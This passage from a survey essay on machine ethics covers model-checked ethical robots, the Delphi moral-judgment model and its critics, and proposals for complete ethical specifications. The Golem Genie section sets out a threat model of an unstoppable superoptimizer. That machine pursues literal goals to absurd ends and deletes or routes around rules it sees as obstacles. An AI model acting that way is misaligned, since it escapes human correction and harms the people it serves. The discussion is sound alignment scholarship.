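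Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, later built an ethical layer for a NAO, a small humanoid robot, with a second NAO as the proxy human. They used Asimov's three laws as test rules without endorsing them. In four experiments, for each of which they plotted five trials, the robot:

- avoided a dangerous place when nobody else was at risk
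- went there when the proxy ordered it to
- stepped in front of the proxy when the proxy was heading for danger
- disobeyed an order until it had stopped the proxy, then carried the order out.

Vanderelst and Winfield rightly call this an additional proof of concept, because the same code produced all four kinds of behaviour. They did not repeat the test with two people in danger. To prevent needless switching, their layer overrides the robot's current plan only if the best option scores at least 0.2 more than the next best. Taken literally, this rule would enforce neither of two equally good rescues, so the robot might carry on with its errand.

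### Checking every possible run

An experiment covers only the runs it includes. Even 33 successes in a row would be statistically compatible with a true failure rate of almost 9%. In model checking, an engineer states a property in logic, and software explores every possible execution of the program to check whether the property always holds. This works only if the number of possible situations is finite and small enough to search.

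Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied the method to the consequence engine. Their model checker, AJPF, works on Java programs, and the original engine was written in Python, so they rewrote it in a small language of their own. The new version first keeps only the actions with the least severe outcomes for humans, then narrows these to the ones with the least severe outcomes for the robot. If several are left, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its goal.

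The team also replaced the arena with a 5 by 5 grid with a hole in the centre. The robot could move to any square in one step, and two humans each had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step. The checker confirmed that the robot always reached its goal. It couldn't confirm that no human ever fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person it needed to reach. The team then added two signals to the model, one for a human in danger and one for a safe path to that human, and verified the weaker property that whenever both signals are on for a human, that human never falls.

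They had not expected this to be true of both humans, since a robot cannot rescue two people at once. It was true only because the layout blocked the robot's path to the second human whenever both moved towards the hole together, so the property did not require a rescue. They used another tool, PRISM, to calculate that the first human never falls and the second falls with a probability of 0.71875, or 23 times in 32. The second human falls so often because the robot cannot detect danger until the humans have moved, and by then it has gone to a far corner on the way to its goal.

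The team also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, a₁ to a₄, and let each have any combination of four predicted outcomes: the human falls, the robot falls, the human has a collision, the robot has a collision. Each action then has 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of outcomes, so the four actions together have 16⁴ = 65,536. The checker explored them all and verified, among other properties, that

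□[selected(a₁) ∧ falls(a₁) → falls(a₂) ∧ falls(a₃) ∧ falls(a₄)]

Here □ means "always", and falls(a) means that the engine predicts a human will fall if the robot takes action a. In words, the engine selects an action that lets a human fall only if every other action would too. Another property is that the engine selects an action that destroys the robot by falling only if each alternative would either destroy it too or harm a human.

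### From the grid to the arena

The results for the isolated engine are stronger than those for the grid because they don't depend on a particular layout. But they apply to the rewritten engine, not the original program that ran on the e-pucks, which added up weighted scores. Dennis and colleagues say that suitable weights can reproduce the same priorities and that the original program used such weights. Extending the guarantee to that program would still require verifying it.

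The grid model is also a poor guide to how often the physical robot fails. The physical robot lost both humans in 14 of 33 runs, but the robot in the grid model never does, because the first human always survives. It can cross the grid in one step, so it can't run out of time while alternating between two rescues, which was the most striking failure in the experiment.

Even the property with □ would not have ruled out that failure, because it applies to one decision at a time and the fault lay in the sequence. Suppose the engine selects a move towards H, and half a second later a move towards the second proxy. If the robot can save only one of them, somebody falls whichever action it takes. Each selection therefore satisfies the property, and the engine can keep alternating until both have fallen. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. The engine simulates only a single action,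 so it cannot predict that an action will leave it with only bad options.

The experiment exposed a problem that nobody had specified in advance. It also tested timing, noise and the accuracy of the engine's predictions, which the check of the isolated engine did not cover. A model checker could probably find the hesitation in a model that included time, if an engineer used it to verify that the robot always saves at least one of two people within reach. An engineer would think to check this property because of the experiment.

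Verification finds errors that occur only in rare combinations. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, warns that a single typing error in the code that scores outcomes could reverse a robot's priorities. A few trials would probably reveal a complete reversal, but they might well miss an error that matters only when three actions lead to a fall and the fourth to two collisions. Checking all 65,536 combinations would catch it. Eight questions to ethicists did not reveal the same kind of fault in GenEth, whose lane clause let a car steer towards a child.

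Neither testing nor verification can show that a robot's priorities are right, just as a proof from an ethical code cannot show that the code is right. Dennis and colleagues verified that their engine always puts humans before the robot. They also say that this is too simple, because it might be acceptable for a robot to come a little too close to someone to avoid being destroyed, an exception their language cannot express.

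### What a practical system would need

In a chapter for the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), Arkin calls formal verification "crucial" and puts battlefield use of ethical autonomy a decade or two away. He cites a system for unmanned aircraft by Dennis, Fisher and others as an example. When an emergency forces an aircraft off its normal plan, a planner proposes alternatives and labels each with the principles it would violate, such as a rule of the air or the rule against colliding with people. The system then ranks the plans by a policy that depends on the context. Model checking established that the system chooses a plan that violates a principle only if the other plans are worse.

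Nallur objects that this method assumes a single context, which the designers have foreseen, and a single applicable plan. The second part is mistaken, since the system exists to choose between plans. The first part is more convincing, because the policy can vary only between contexts that somebody has thought of. The guarantee also depends on the planner's labels being correct.

*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) includes risk in models of ethical decisions by using fuzzy methods, in which a statement such as "the risk is high" can be true to a degree. This addresses a gap in the consequence engine, which predicts one outcome for each action and so cannot weigh a small chance of a fall against a certain collision. The title also separates verification from validation, which checks whether a model's behaviour is what people want. The paper discusses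 both Dennis and colleagues' model checking and the Andersons' Ethical Turing Test, which it counts as validation.

In their 2018 survey, Dennis and Fisher set aside the question of which moral theory is correct and ask what an ethical layer would need even if philosophers agreed. They derive six requirements from the existing systems, including Arkin's and Winfield's:

- It must handle several objectives at once, since safety, privacy and the robot's own task can conflict.
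- It must combine different kinds of evidence. A simulator can predict a collision, but not whether a patient will feel that a robot has overruled her.
- It must often reason in real time.
- It must be proactive, which means that it can propose an action as well as veto one.
- People must be able to find out why it made a decision.
- Engineers must be able to verify it.

The two designs have almost opposite strengths. The governor can report which prohibition blocked an attack, but it mainly vetoes actions. The consequence engine acts within half a second and can start a rescue, but it relies only on a simulation of movement, and its weighted sum explains little to a person the robot has bumped into. The time available also depends heavily on the job. Arkin later adapted the governor for a robot that watches conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their carers, and intervenes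 when, for instance, voices rise. That robot has much longer to reason than one that must stop somebody from falling into a hole.

To be proactive, a robot may need to ask before it acts. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a robot in the home of a man who smokes. The robot might check that he knows the risks and then leave him alone, because people are entitled to smoke in their own homes. It could not learn what he knows from a list of prohibitions or a simulation of his movements.

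Dennis and Fisher propose a system in which several specialised programs would each assess one feature, such as safety or privacy, and a central "ethical arbiter" would apply explicit rules to their reports. Engineers could then verify the arbiter separately, much as Dennis and colleagues verified the isolated engine, and test the specialised programs in the field. Dennis and Fisher say that this architecture does not solve any of the six problems by itself. It does make failures easier to trace. If a drone mistook wedding guests for a convoy, investigators could see that the arbiter had applied its rules correctly to a false report, and that the recognition software needed fixing.

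## Delphi: a research prototype judged as a moral adviser

Delphi takes a description of a situation in ordinary English and returns a short moral judgment, such as "it's rude". Arkin's governor and Winfield's robots, by contrast, depended on other software to describe each situation in terms their rules could use. Liwei Jiang and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI or the University of Washington, released Delphi in October 2021 as a research prototype with a public website. Visitors soon found absurd and offensive answers, and some critics argued that nobody should build such a system. Much of the dispute was about whether Delphi predicted what people would say or advised them what to do.

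### From Reddit posts to moral judgments

Like Guarini's network, Delphi learned from examples, but on a far larger scale. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe how they built it in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). They started from Unicorn, a version of Google's general language model T5 that had been trained further on questions about common sense. T5 has 11 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They chose Unicorn because moral judgments often depend on everyday facts. For example, you can't see what is wrong with asking a child to touch an electric socket with a coin unless you know about electric shocks.

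The team then trained Unicorn on the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million examples that each pair a situation or claim with a judgment. Nearly 90% of the examples come from one source.

| Source | Examples | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | Rules of thumb for everyday situations |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Short stories with a moral and an immoral action |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Online posts, labelled for offensiveness |
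| ETHICS | 21,000 | Clear-cut moral situations |

Crowdworkers, who are paid to do small tasks online, supplied the judgments. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) report in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that every source took at least some of its situations from Reddit, in several cases largely from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The crowdworkers are overwhelmingly white and American in the sources that describe them.

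The 1.7 million examples represent fewer than 1.7 million separate judgments, because the team's software could make more than one example from the same judgment. For instance, it used the rule "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to produce the claim "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the answer "no, it is kind".

Delphi originally had three modes. In free-form mode, the user describes a situation, and Delphi classifies it as good, bad or up to the individual and adds a phrase such as "it's irresponsible". In yes/no mode, the user enters a claim, and Delphi agrees or disagrees. For example, it answers "women cannot be scientists" with "no, women can". A third mode, which the website later dropped, ranked two actions using data from a fifth source, Scruples. In this mode, Delphi rated stabbing someone with a cheeseburger as more acceptable than stabbing someone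 over a cheeseburger. Talat and colleagues point out that the first phrase could also describe stabbing a person who has a cheeseburger.

Delphi can often adjust its answers to context. It answers "it's wrong" to "killing a bear", "it's okay" if the purpose is to save a child, and "it's wrong" if the purpose is to please one. It also answers that exploding a nuclear bomb to save a child is wrong.

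### What an accuracy of 92.8% means

Jiang and colleagues sampled 1,000 held-out examples, asked three crowdworkers whether each of Delphi's answers was plausible, and took the majority view. Delphi scored 92.8%, slightly more than the 92.1% the team had announced in 2021. The 2025 article compares Delphi with several general language models from OpenAI.

| Model | Accuracy on the Norm Bank |
|---|---|
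| Delphi | 92.8% |
| GPT-3, with examples in its prompt | 82.8% |
| GPT-4, without examples | 79.5% |
| GPT-3.5, without examples | 79.4% |
| GPT-3, without examples | 60.2% |

The team concludes that general models have a limited moral sense and that AI systems need explicit moral teaching. But GPT-3 with examples scored higher than GPT-4 without them, even though GPT-4 is a much stronger model. The examples probably helped by showing GPT-3 what kind of answer crowdworkers give, and Delphi was trained on more than a million examples. In a separate experiment, Delphi reached 86.9% after training on 0.1% of the data, fewer than 2,000 examples. The rest of the data raised this only to 93.2%. So either the underlying model already had most of the knowledge the test requires, or most of the test is easy.

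In experiments from 2026, six leading language models generally outperformed non-expert humans on the usual kind of ethical vignette, but the humans did better when the researchers embedded the morally relevant features among irrelevant details. Delphi's short questions rarely test the ability to pick out morally relevant features, because whoever writes the question has already left out the irrelevant details.

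The score supports the claim that Delphi can predict crowdworkers' judgments, although "plausible" is a lenient standard. Someone who would call it rude to ignore a friend's phone call might still accept "it's okay" as a plausible answer. A harder test used 259 situations that the team wrote with varying amounts of context. When added context changed people's judgments, Delphi's answers always moved in the same direction, but they matched the size of the change only 74.5% of the time.

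Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi on ETHICS, a separate dataset that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues designed in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) to measure whether a language model can predict widespread moral judgments. It covers justice, well-being, duties, virtues and commonsense morality. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues found that the models of the time had a "promising but incomplete" ability to make these predictions. Given 100 training examples from each of the five areas, Delphi outperformed T5 and Unicorn by between 2.5% and 100.9%. These are relative improvements, so they do not show how accurate Delphi was. A rise from 20% to 40% correct would count as a 100% improvement, and so would a rise from 45% to 90%.

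Delphi's training data included the short commonsense scenarios from ETHICS but not the other four areas. Its results in those four areas suggest that training on everyday judgments also helps it predict the verdicts of particular moral theories. This makes Delphi a decent proof of concept for prediction but a strange candidate for a moral authority, since a hundred examples are enough to adapt it to either utilitarianism or an ethics of duty.

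### The website and its visitors

According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the website initially billed Delphi as a "moral machine", and visitors found it relatively easy to get racist, sexist or pro-genocidal answers. Other answers were odd. Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that it rated becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable".

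Some press coverage presented Delphi as more than a predictor. Discover's headline was *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, although few of the test questions were dilemmas. The text of GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong* was more careful, describing Delphi as a system that models people's judgments.

The ridiculous answers are little evidence against the 92.8% score, because that score allows for many failures. If 10,000 visitors each ask ten questions as easy as those in the test, 7.2% of the answers, or 7,200, will be implausible, and people share the worst ones. Many visitors were also trying to break the system, so their questions were harder. But an adviser that gives thousands of bad answers, with nothing to mark them as bad, is not usable.

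AI Weirdness' *Stealing a giraffe from the zoo* quotes a more fundamental objection from Mike Cook, who said that "there's no possible 'working' version of this". Cook may be right if the goal is a machine that knows right from wrong. But a machine that predicts what American crowdworkers will say is clearly possible, and Delphi is close to being one for simple questions.

The team added a disclaimer within days and soon required visitors to tick three boxes before asking anything. One version of the disclaimer read, "Model outputs should not be used for advice for humans." The team selected 78,131 of the visitors' questions, many about gender, race or other identities, and had crowdworkers correct the answers. It used these corrections to train an improved model, Delphi+.

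The team's description of its work changed too. In the 2021 paper, the team aimed to assess how well language models "make moral decisions", according to a passage quoted in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), an early response by Talat and others. In the 2025 article, the team describes a system that predicts the moral judgments of US participants, and names the bias towards educated white crowdworkers near the beginning. It says Delphi is certainly not ready to be an authoritative guide to everyday decisions, and leaves open whether a successor should ever give moral advice.

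### Bad predictions and bad opinions

Delphi's bad answers fall into two groups that people often confuse. The first group is bad predictions of what crowdworkers would say. Almost no crowdworker would approve of "performing genocide if it creates jobs", so a system that approves of it has described their judgments wrongly, and we can see this without a moral theory. The team can reply that Delphi was built for everyday situations, which don't include genocide, but the website accepted any question.

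Other answers may be accurate predictions of bad opinions. If most of the crowdworkers shared a prejudice against homeless people, a perfect predictor would reproduce it. More training on their judgments would then make the system better at its stated task without making its answers morally better.

Jiang and colleagues looked for such prejudice by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They treated every disagreement with these statements as evidence of bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the 8,094 statements, most often those about people of low social status and people from regions in conflict. When the team replaced "have" with "should have", the rate fell to 0.2%. Delphi+ disagreed with 0.7% of the statements in the first wording and 0.1% in the second.

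The test is sensible for software that might influence how people are treated, but it does not measure how well Delphi predicts crowdworkers' judgments. The team did not ask crowdworkers about the 8,094 statements, so some of the answers counted as errors could be correct predictions. The effect of "should" also suggests that some of Delphi's disagreements were about whether poor people enjoy a right in practice, not whether they ought to.

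The team had applied a similar standard in the 2021 paper. Discover reports that they listed Delphi's treatment of illegal acts as a weakness and wrote that being in a hurry should never be an acceptable reason for running a red light. This is a moral claim, and the team did not make it conditional on what crowdworkers think. So they, like their critics, were judging whether Delphi's answers were morally right as well as whether they matched people's opinions.

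### Can a description of opinion give moral answers?

Talat and colleagues argue that the problem lies in the task and that better accuracy would not solve it. The main part of their argument can be put in five steps:

1. The Norm Bank records what certain people judged at a certain time, so a model trained on it can at best predict what those people would say.
2. What most people think is not necessarily right.
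3. Delphi answers new questions with moral judgments, and a moral judgment prescribes how things ought to be.
4. So Delphi is a normative system, even if its authors call it descriptive.
5. A normative system that takes its answers from common opinion treats common opinion as correct, which step 2 gives us no reason to do.

Jiang and colleagues accept the first step. To support the second, Talat and colleagues contrast morality with a famous contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close. The average could be accurate because the ox had a weight that anyone could check, but moral questions can't be checked by measurement. They also mention prejudice against Roma people, which is the majority view in parts of Europe. The second step is hard to deny, and even someone who trusts the majority on most questions can accept it.

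Talat and colleagues describe the method as averaging, which is only partly accurate. By their own account, such a model learns by minimising

−Σ log p(j | s)

where p(j | s) is the probability that the model gives to judgment j in situation s. Suppose that 60 of 100 crowdworkers call an act wrong and 40 call it okay. If p is the model's probability for "wrong", the sum is −60 log p − 40 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.6. An ideally trained model would therefore preserve the disagreement. The website concealed it by printing one verdict, so the minority's opinion disappeared only when the answer reached the screen.

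This matters for the third step, which is the weakest. Talat and colleagues hold that providing ethical judgments is normative regardless of context. But predicting a court's decisions is different from sentencing someone, and an anthropologist can record what villagers consider shameful without condemning it. If Delphi had printed "about 60% of American crowdworkers would call this wrong", the same model's output would have been a factual claim that a survey could check. Talat and colleagues themselves allow that a good enough dataset might help describe a population's views, provided researchers compare the method with surveys and experiments.

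Step 4 is true of the website that visitors used, but it does not follow for every possible use of the model. Visitors typed a question such as "can I drive a friend to the airport without a license?" and received a bare verdict. In ordinary English, "it's wrong" expresses a moral judgment, not a report about crowdworkers. The 2021 paper encouraged this normative reading by praising Delphi for "strong moral reasoning capabilities", even though it also called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics.

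Talat and colleagues also object that many of the judgments are not moral ones. Delphi's answer to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "it's bad", which is health advice. Jiang and colleagues reply that, according to recent moral psychology, no coherent line separates moral norms from social conventions. This is a reasonable defence for including judgments about rudeness, but it doesn't cover health advice.

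The critics' most ambitious claim is that any model for this task is "unsafe at any accuracy". They argue that ethics develops through debate, and a machine's verdict leaves nobody to debate with. The crowdworkers don't know how a model has used their judgments, the model cannot be held to account, and its developers can say that it merely reflects the public. This is a strong objection to hiding such a model in software that decides who gets a loan, because a rejected applicant would have no one to argue with. It has little force against using the model to study opinion, because such research, like an accurate opinion poll, doesn't prevent debate and may even start one.

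### The reply from Delphi's authors

Jiang and colleagues respond in their 2025 article that AI systems already sort job applications and drive cars, so their makers cannot avoid moral questions by leaving morality out. Talat and colleagues would prefer safeguards like a seat belt, which protects people without understanding ethics. This works well for a known danger, but a chatbot that anyone can ask about anything faces too many dangers for its makers to design a separate safeguard for each.

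The team also argues that learning from many people reduces the influence of the researchers' own values. That is true of the individual verdicts, but the researchers still chose whose judgments to collect, how to phrase the questions and which errors to correct.

The Delphi team justifies its method by citing a "decision procedure for ethics" that Rawls proposed in 1951, a forerunner of the reflective equilibrium behind MedEthEx. The comparison does not support the claim that Delphi is purely descriptive, because Rawls was looking for a way to justify moral principles and wanted considered judgments from competent, impartial judges. The team acknowledges that Rawls later added principles of justice to correct common prejudices, and says that Delphi implements only the half that starts from people's judgments.

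Olson argues in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* that a purely empirical system gives ethical answers only if the people it learns from happen to do so. Olson therefore thinks a machine should grasp some basic moral norms without relying on anyone's testimony.

Jiang and colleagues tried to make Delphi's verdicts depend less on luck by building a hybrid system. It splits a situation into parts, collects Delphi's judgments on the whole, the parts and some paraphrases, and adds judgments from ten rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It then searches for the largest consistent set of judgments and takes a majority vote. For "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi's judgment that achieving a greater good is positive conflicts with most of the others, so the system discards it and gives a negative verdict. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on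 difficult questions from the website but fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank.

The team calls these rules a proof of concept and says it is not endorsing Gert's theory. But anyone who uses the hybrid system to correct popular opinion has to endorse some set of rules, or they would have no reason to call the changes corrections. Talat and colleagues are right on this point, and the word "descriptive" is no longer accurate.

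The reply is stronger on disagreement. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence from law, anthropology and psychology that people's moral systems have much in common, which a machine could perhaps learn. Talat and colleagues would answer that most people once accepted slavery. A machine can rely on agreement to learn that stabbing people is wrong, but agreement is a poor guide when a minority is trying to change everyone's mind.

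### Intentions, interface and foreseeable use

Suppose a bank's researchers train a model to predict which applicants its loan officers would reject, and publish it as a study of loan officers. The bank then puts the model on its website, where applicants enter their details and see the word "rejected". The study still describes loan officers, but the bank is now using the model to make decisions, or at least appears to be. The researchers' intentions don't help an applicant who leaves without a loan.

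Delphi's case is similar but milder. If a proposal should be judged as what its authors present it to be, then everything they show the public counts. They described Delphi as a prototype in the paper, but they named the website Ask Delphi, after the Greek oracle, and it displayed verdicts without indicating whose they were. A visitor who hadn't seen the paper could reasonably take this as an offer of moral advice, and the authors could have avoided that with a different sentence on the screen.

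The disclaimer changed what the website claimed to offer, so it would be unfair to judge the later version as if it were the first. But the disclaimer was a weak correction, because every answer was still phrased as advice. Showing how crowdworkers' opinions divided would have been better, because visitors would have seen what the model was predicting each time they used it.

A proposal should not count as a moral adviser just because people can be expected to use it as one. Someone could mistake Guarini's toy network for an adviser, and if that made it one, nobody could safely publish an illustration. But foreseeable use does affect what researchers owe to other people. A team that puts a system on a public website can expect visitors to ask about real decisions and to test it with offensive questions, so it should look for likely harms before the launch. A critic can therefore accept that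 Delphi was only an experiment and still blame the team for how it ran the experiment.

Researchers can also study Delphi without treating it as a moral adviser. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) treats it as a prototype and probes which moral philosophy its answers reflect. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023) audits its answers on controversial US political issues and considers it a useful sandbox for studying how to align a model with a diverse population. For these purposes, Delphi's answers don't need to be right, and a biased answer is a finding.

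Jiang and colleagues also used Delphi to choose the most morally positive sentences for computer-written stories. Human raters scored these stories 12.1% to 30.5% higher for prosocial content than those from the best alternatives, with no loss in writing quality. These ratings are suitable evidence for judging Delphi as a tool that guides another program's writing, but they would not be enough for a system that counsels people in trouble.

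Access to Delphi now suits a research project better than the open website did. On the project's page, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues ask researchers to fill in a form for the Norm Bank and to email Jiang for the model. Few people will do that to get advice on an everyday question, such as whether they may ignore a phone call from their boss.

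## Proposals for a complete specification and the case against partial ones

Delphi gave thousands of bad answers, but visitors could ignore them. Some writers on machine ethics discuss a far more powerful machine that people could neither ignore nor switch off. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) considers what would happen if such a machine followed machine ethicists' moral theories and methods. Because the machine would apply its principles to everything, the paper in effect requires a complete solution that settles how a machine should act in every case it may meet.

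### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm imagine an unstoppable genie that says it will return in fifty years. You must then give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce to the letter throughout the universe, forever. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory anyone tells it. They call it the Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that does exactly as it is told.

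The genie stands for what they call a machine superoptimizer, an AI that is extremely good at achieving its goals, whatever those are, in a wide variety of environments. They avoid the word "superintelligence" because people associate intelligence with good qualities such as honesty, and being good at achieving goals doesn't make a machine honest. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. An AI that improves itself could become so powerful that people could not stop it from achieving its goals.
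2. It would pursue exactly the goals its programmers gave it, by methods they did not expect, and without the common sense that makes people stop short of absurd results.
3. Every moral theory that anyone has stated so far has consequences that people would reject if a machine enforced it everywhere.
4. So a superoptimizer that ran on any of these theories would produce a world that people do not want.
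5. Existing proposals in machine ethics rely on such theories, on rules, or on learning from cases, so they would fail in a superoptimizer too.

Suppose the programmers tell the machine to maximise human pleasure. They have to define pleasure, and Muehlhauser and Helm cite research that describes it as something certain brain regions add to a sensation. Under that definition, the machine could follow the instruction by rebuilding everyone's brain so that lying motionless on the ground is as pleasant as anything can be. If the programmers define pleasure more broadly, as any reward signal, the machine could follow the instruction by filling its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each with its signal at the maximum.

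### How far the premises hold

Muehlhauser and Helm take the first premise from other writers and hardly defend it. The second requires only that the machine's goals don't include what its programmers meant but failed to write down. It doesn't imply that the machine would be too stupid to understand them, since a superoptimizer could know that people hate its plan.

The argument assumes a machine with a utility function, which is a formula that assigns a value to each possible state of the world. Muehlhauser and Helm set aside machines that learn by maximising reward. Large language models have no written formula of this kind either, so the premise doesn't apply to them as it stands. Müller (2016), in *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, makes the more general point that a superintelligence might not be an agent with goals at all. These objections limit which machines the argument covers,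 but they don't show that other kinds would be safe.

The evidence for the third premise is the long history of counterexamples in moral philosophy. For instance, a theory on which promises bind strictly may require you to keep a lunch appointment when you could be saving the victim of a car crash. But Muehlhauser and Helm admit that they cannot show that every theory would fail. The theories they had no space to examine include Ross's prima facie duties, for which they cite the team behind MedEthEx. So the premise generalises from theories that philosophers have already found fault with. It is about what people would accept, and most people are not convinced hedonists, so a hedonist's reply that trillions of blissful minds would be a wonderful result would do little to weaken it.

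Muehlhauser and Helm also argue from psychology that people can't easily write down what they value. In one experiment, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Very few noticed, and the rest explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. This is decent evidence that people misunderstand their own preferences, though they may still be right about more basic ones, such as not wanting to spend their lives lying on the ground.

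The fifth premise needs separate arguments for rules and for learning. A superoptimizer would treat a rule outside its goals as an obstacle, and could delete it or build another machine without it. If the programmers make "do not harm humans" part of its goals, they have to define harm, which is as hard as defining pleasure. A machine that learns from cases may learn the wrong rule. Muehlhauser and Helm repeat a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks in photographs of a forest. The network did well on new photographs from the same batches, but it had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because the photographs with tanks came from a sunny day. The story may be a legend, but the same problem arises with MedEthEx, where two different rules fitted all four training cases and gave opposite advice about a patient who refuses a vaccine.

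### Brundage's limits on any guarantee

Brundage (2014), in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, criticizes machine ethics without assuming a superoptimizer. He accepts that the field may make good behaviour more likely in some situations, but argues that it cannot guarantee good behaviour because of the nature of ethics, the limited computing power of any agent, and the complexity of the world. He adds that even a technical solution would not be enough to ensure that intelligent systems are good for society.

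The first reason is that a machine cannot be guaranteed to give the right answer if nobody can establish what that answer is. This problem also arose with GenEth, whose outside ethicists split evenly on six of 28 questions.

The amount of computation required is easy to underestimate. If a robot can choose among ten actions at each of twenty steps, it has 10²⁰ possible plans, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need more than 3,000 years. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) replaces informal discussions like Brundage's with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. A robot can use shortcuts, but it may then miss the best plan, so shortcuts can't provide a guarantee.

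Some problems cannot be solved by any algorithm, even with unlimited time. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) describes a robot guard that should release an engineer if the control program she wrote works properly and hold her if it is malicious. The guard has all the information, and nothing happens by chance. Yet no algorithm can give the right answer for every program she might have written, for much the same reason that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. The guard could still be useful if it released only engineers whose programs it had proved safe, though it would then hold some innocent ones.

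The third reason is that a machine with sound principles and plenty of computing power can still fail because of outside circumstances, as when a hospital robot received false records showing that the doctors had authorised the end of life support. Brundage also argues that if one company sells only well-behaved robots, a customer who wants a badly behaved one can go to a competitor.

All this makes a complete solution look impossible, but the engineer's case suggests a more modest aim. The rule for the guard is already complete, since it determines what to do with every engineer, and lacks only a procedure for applying it. So someone could in principle specify the right action in every case without giving a machine a way to find it.

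### MetaEthical.AI

Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that such a specification might give the machine the values people would have if they knew more and had the desires they want to have. Someone who craves cake but wishes she didn't would then not count as simply wanting cake. The best-known proposal of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition". Muehlhauser and Helm leave open whose values to extrapolate, how to extrapolate them, and whether the results would agree, so they recommend a line of research rather than claim a solution.

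June Ku tried to write out a specification in full. Her project, MetaEthical.AI, is an ethical goal function for AI, written as code in a programming language based on set theory. She introduced it around 2019 in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*. She assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model, which records what brings about what, of the world and of the adult human brains in it. Her outline in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* then has roughly these steps:

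1. For each brain, find the decision algorithm that it carries out, which describes the brain in terms of beliefs, preferences and decisions.
2. Work out what the beliefs and preferences refer to, starting with sensations and building up to ideas such as "the cause of this sensation".
3. Simulate every way in which the person could develop, and combine the resulting values. A version of the person counts for more if it better satisfies the person's own standards for what to value and how to decide, if it is still recognisably the same person, and if it is more likely.
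4. Express everyone's values as preferences about events in the world, so that they can be compared.
5. Combine these preferences into a single ranking, which becomes the AI's goal.

The first step uses a precise idea of what it is for a brain to carry out an algorithm. Let b be a state of the brain, T(b) the state that follows it, f a translation from brain states into beliefs and preferences, and D the algorithm. The requirement is roughly that

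f(T(b)) = D(f(b))

The result must be the same whether we let the brain run and then translate, or translate first and then run the algorithm. Many contrived translations could pass this test, so Ku also prefers algorithms that describe the brain's workings briefly, explain as much as possible and represent the person as coherent and rational.

Most of the moral judgment happens in the third step. Suppose a man enjoys smoking but wishes he didn't. In one simulated future he loses the desire after thinking about what he wants from life, and in another he loses it because of a head injury. The first future counts for more because his own standards produced the change. Ku calls a change with any other cause a distortion.

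The design has an advantage over the theories that Muehlhauser and Helm reject. It tells the machine how to find out what people value without assuming the answer, so it contains no definition of pleasure or harm for the machine to take literally. It also doesn't treat anyone's present judgment as correct, whereas MedEthEx and GenEth treat ethicists' judgment that way. Ku thinks that even the most virtuous people in history had glaring moral flaws, and that "aligning superintelligence requires superhuman performance on ethics."

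### What Ku settled and what she assumed

Ku hopes to have "largely succeeded in turning the philosophical problems" of getting an AI to share human values into an engineering problem. But she calls the work an initial prototype and likens it to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no real computer could run.

Nobody can run MetaEthical.AI either. One part requires the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, which no algorithm can always compute. Ku says that an approximation could replace that part and that the rest is computable in principle, though it would take an absurd amount of time. When she answered readers' questions, about 42% of the procedures had automated tests, and those were generally the easier ones. Nobody has seen what MetaEthical.AI would recommend for even one person, whereas Jeremy, the pleasure calculator, produces an answer that a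 critic can dispute.

If Muehlhauser and Helm's second premise is true, a superoptimizer with an approximate goal would pursue the errors in that goal as energetically as the rest of it. An idealisation like this would therefore be dangerous here, though it would be harmless in many sciences. An engineer who ignores air resistance, for example, gets a slightly wrong answer. Ku replies that a practical version would keep the exact definition as its target and use approximations only to estimate it. That is better than making the approximation the goal, but somebody still has to design a machine that works this way.

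Readers of the outline found gaps that more computing power would not fill. One pointed out that the final step ranks outcomes but doesn't specify how to treat risk. If the machine must choose between a middling outcome and a gamble with a 50% chance of the best outcome and a 50% chance of the worst, the ranking doesn't determine which to pick. Ku agreed that she would have to change this. Almost every real decision involves some risk, so this was a large gap in a specification meant to be complete, but it was easy to find because she had stated the function so exactly.

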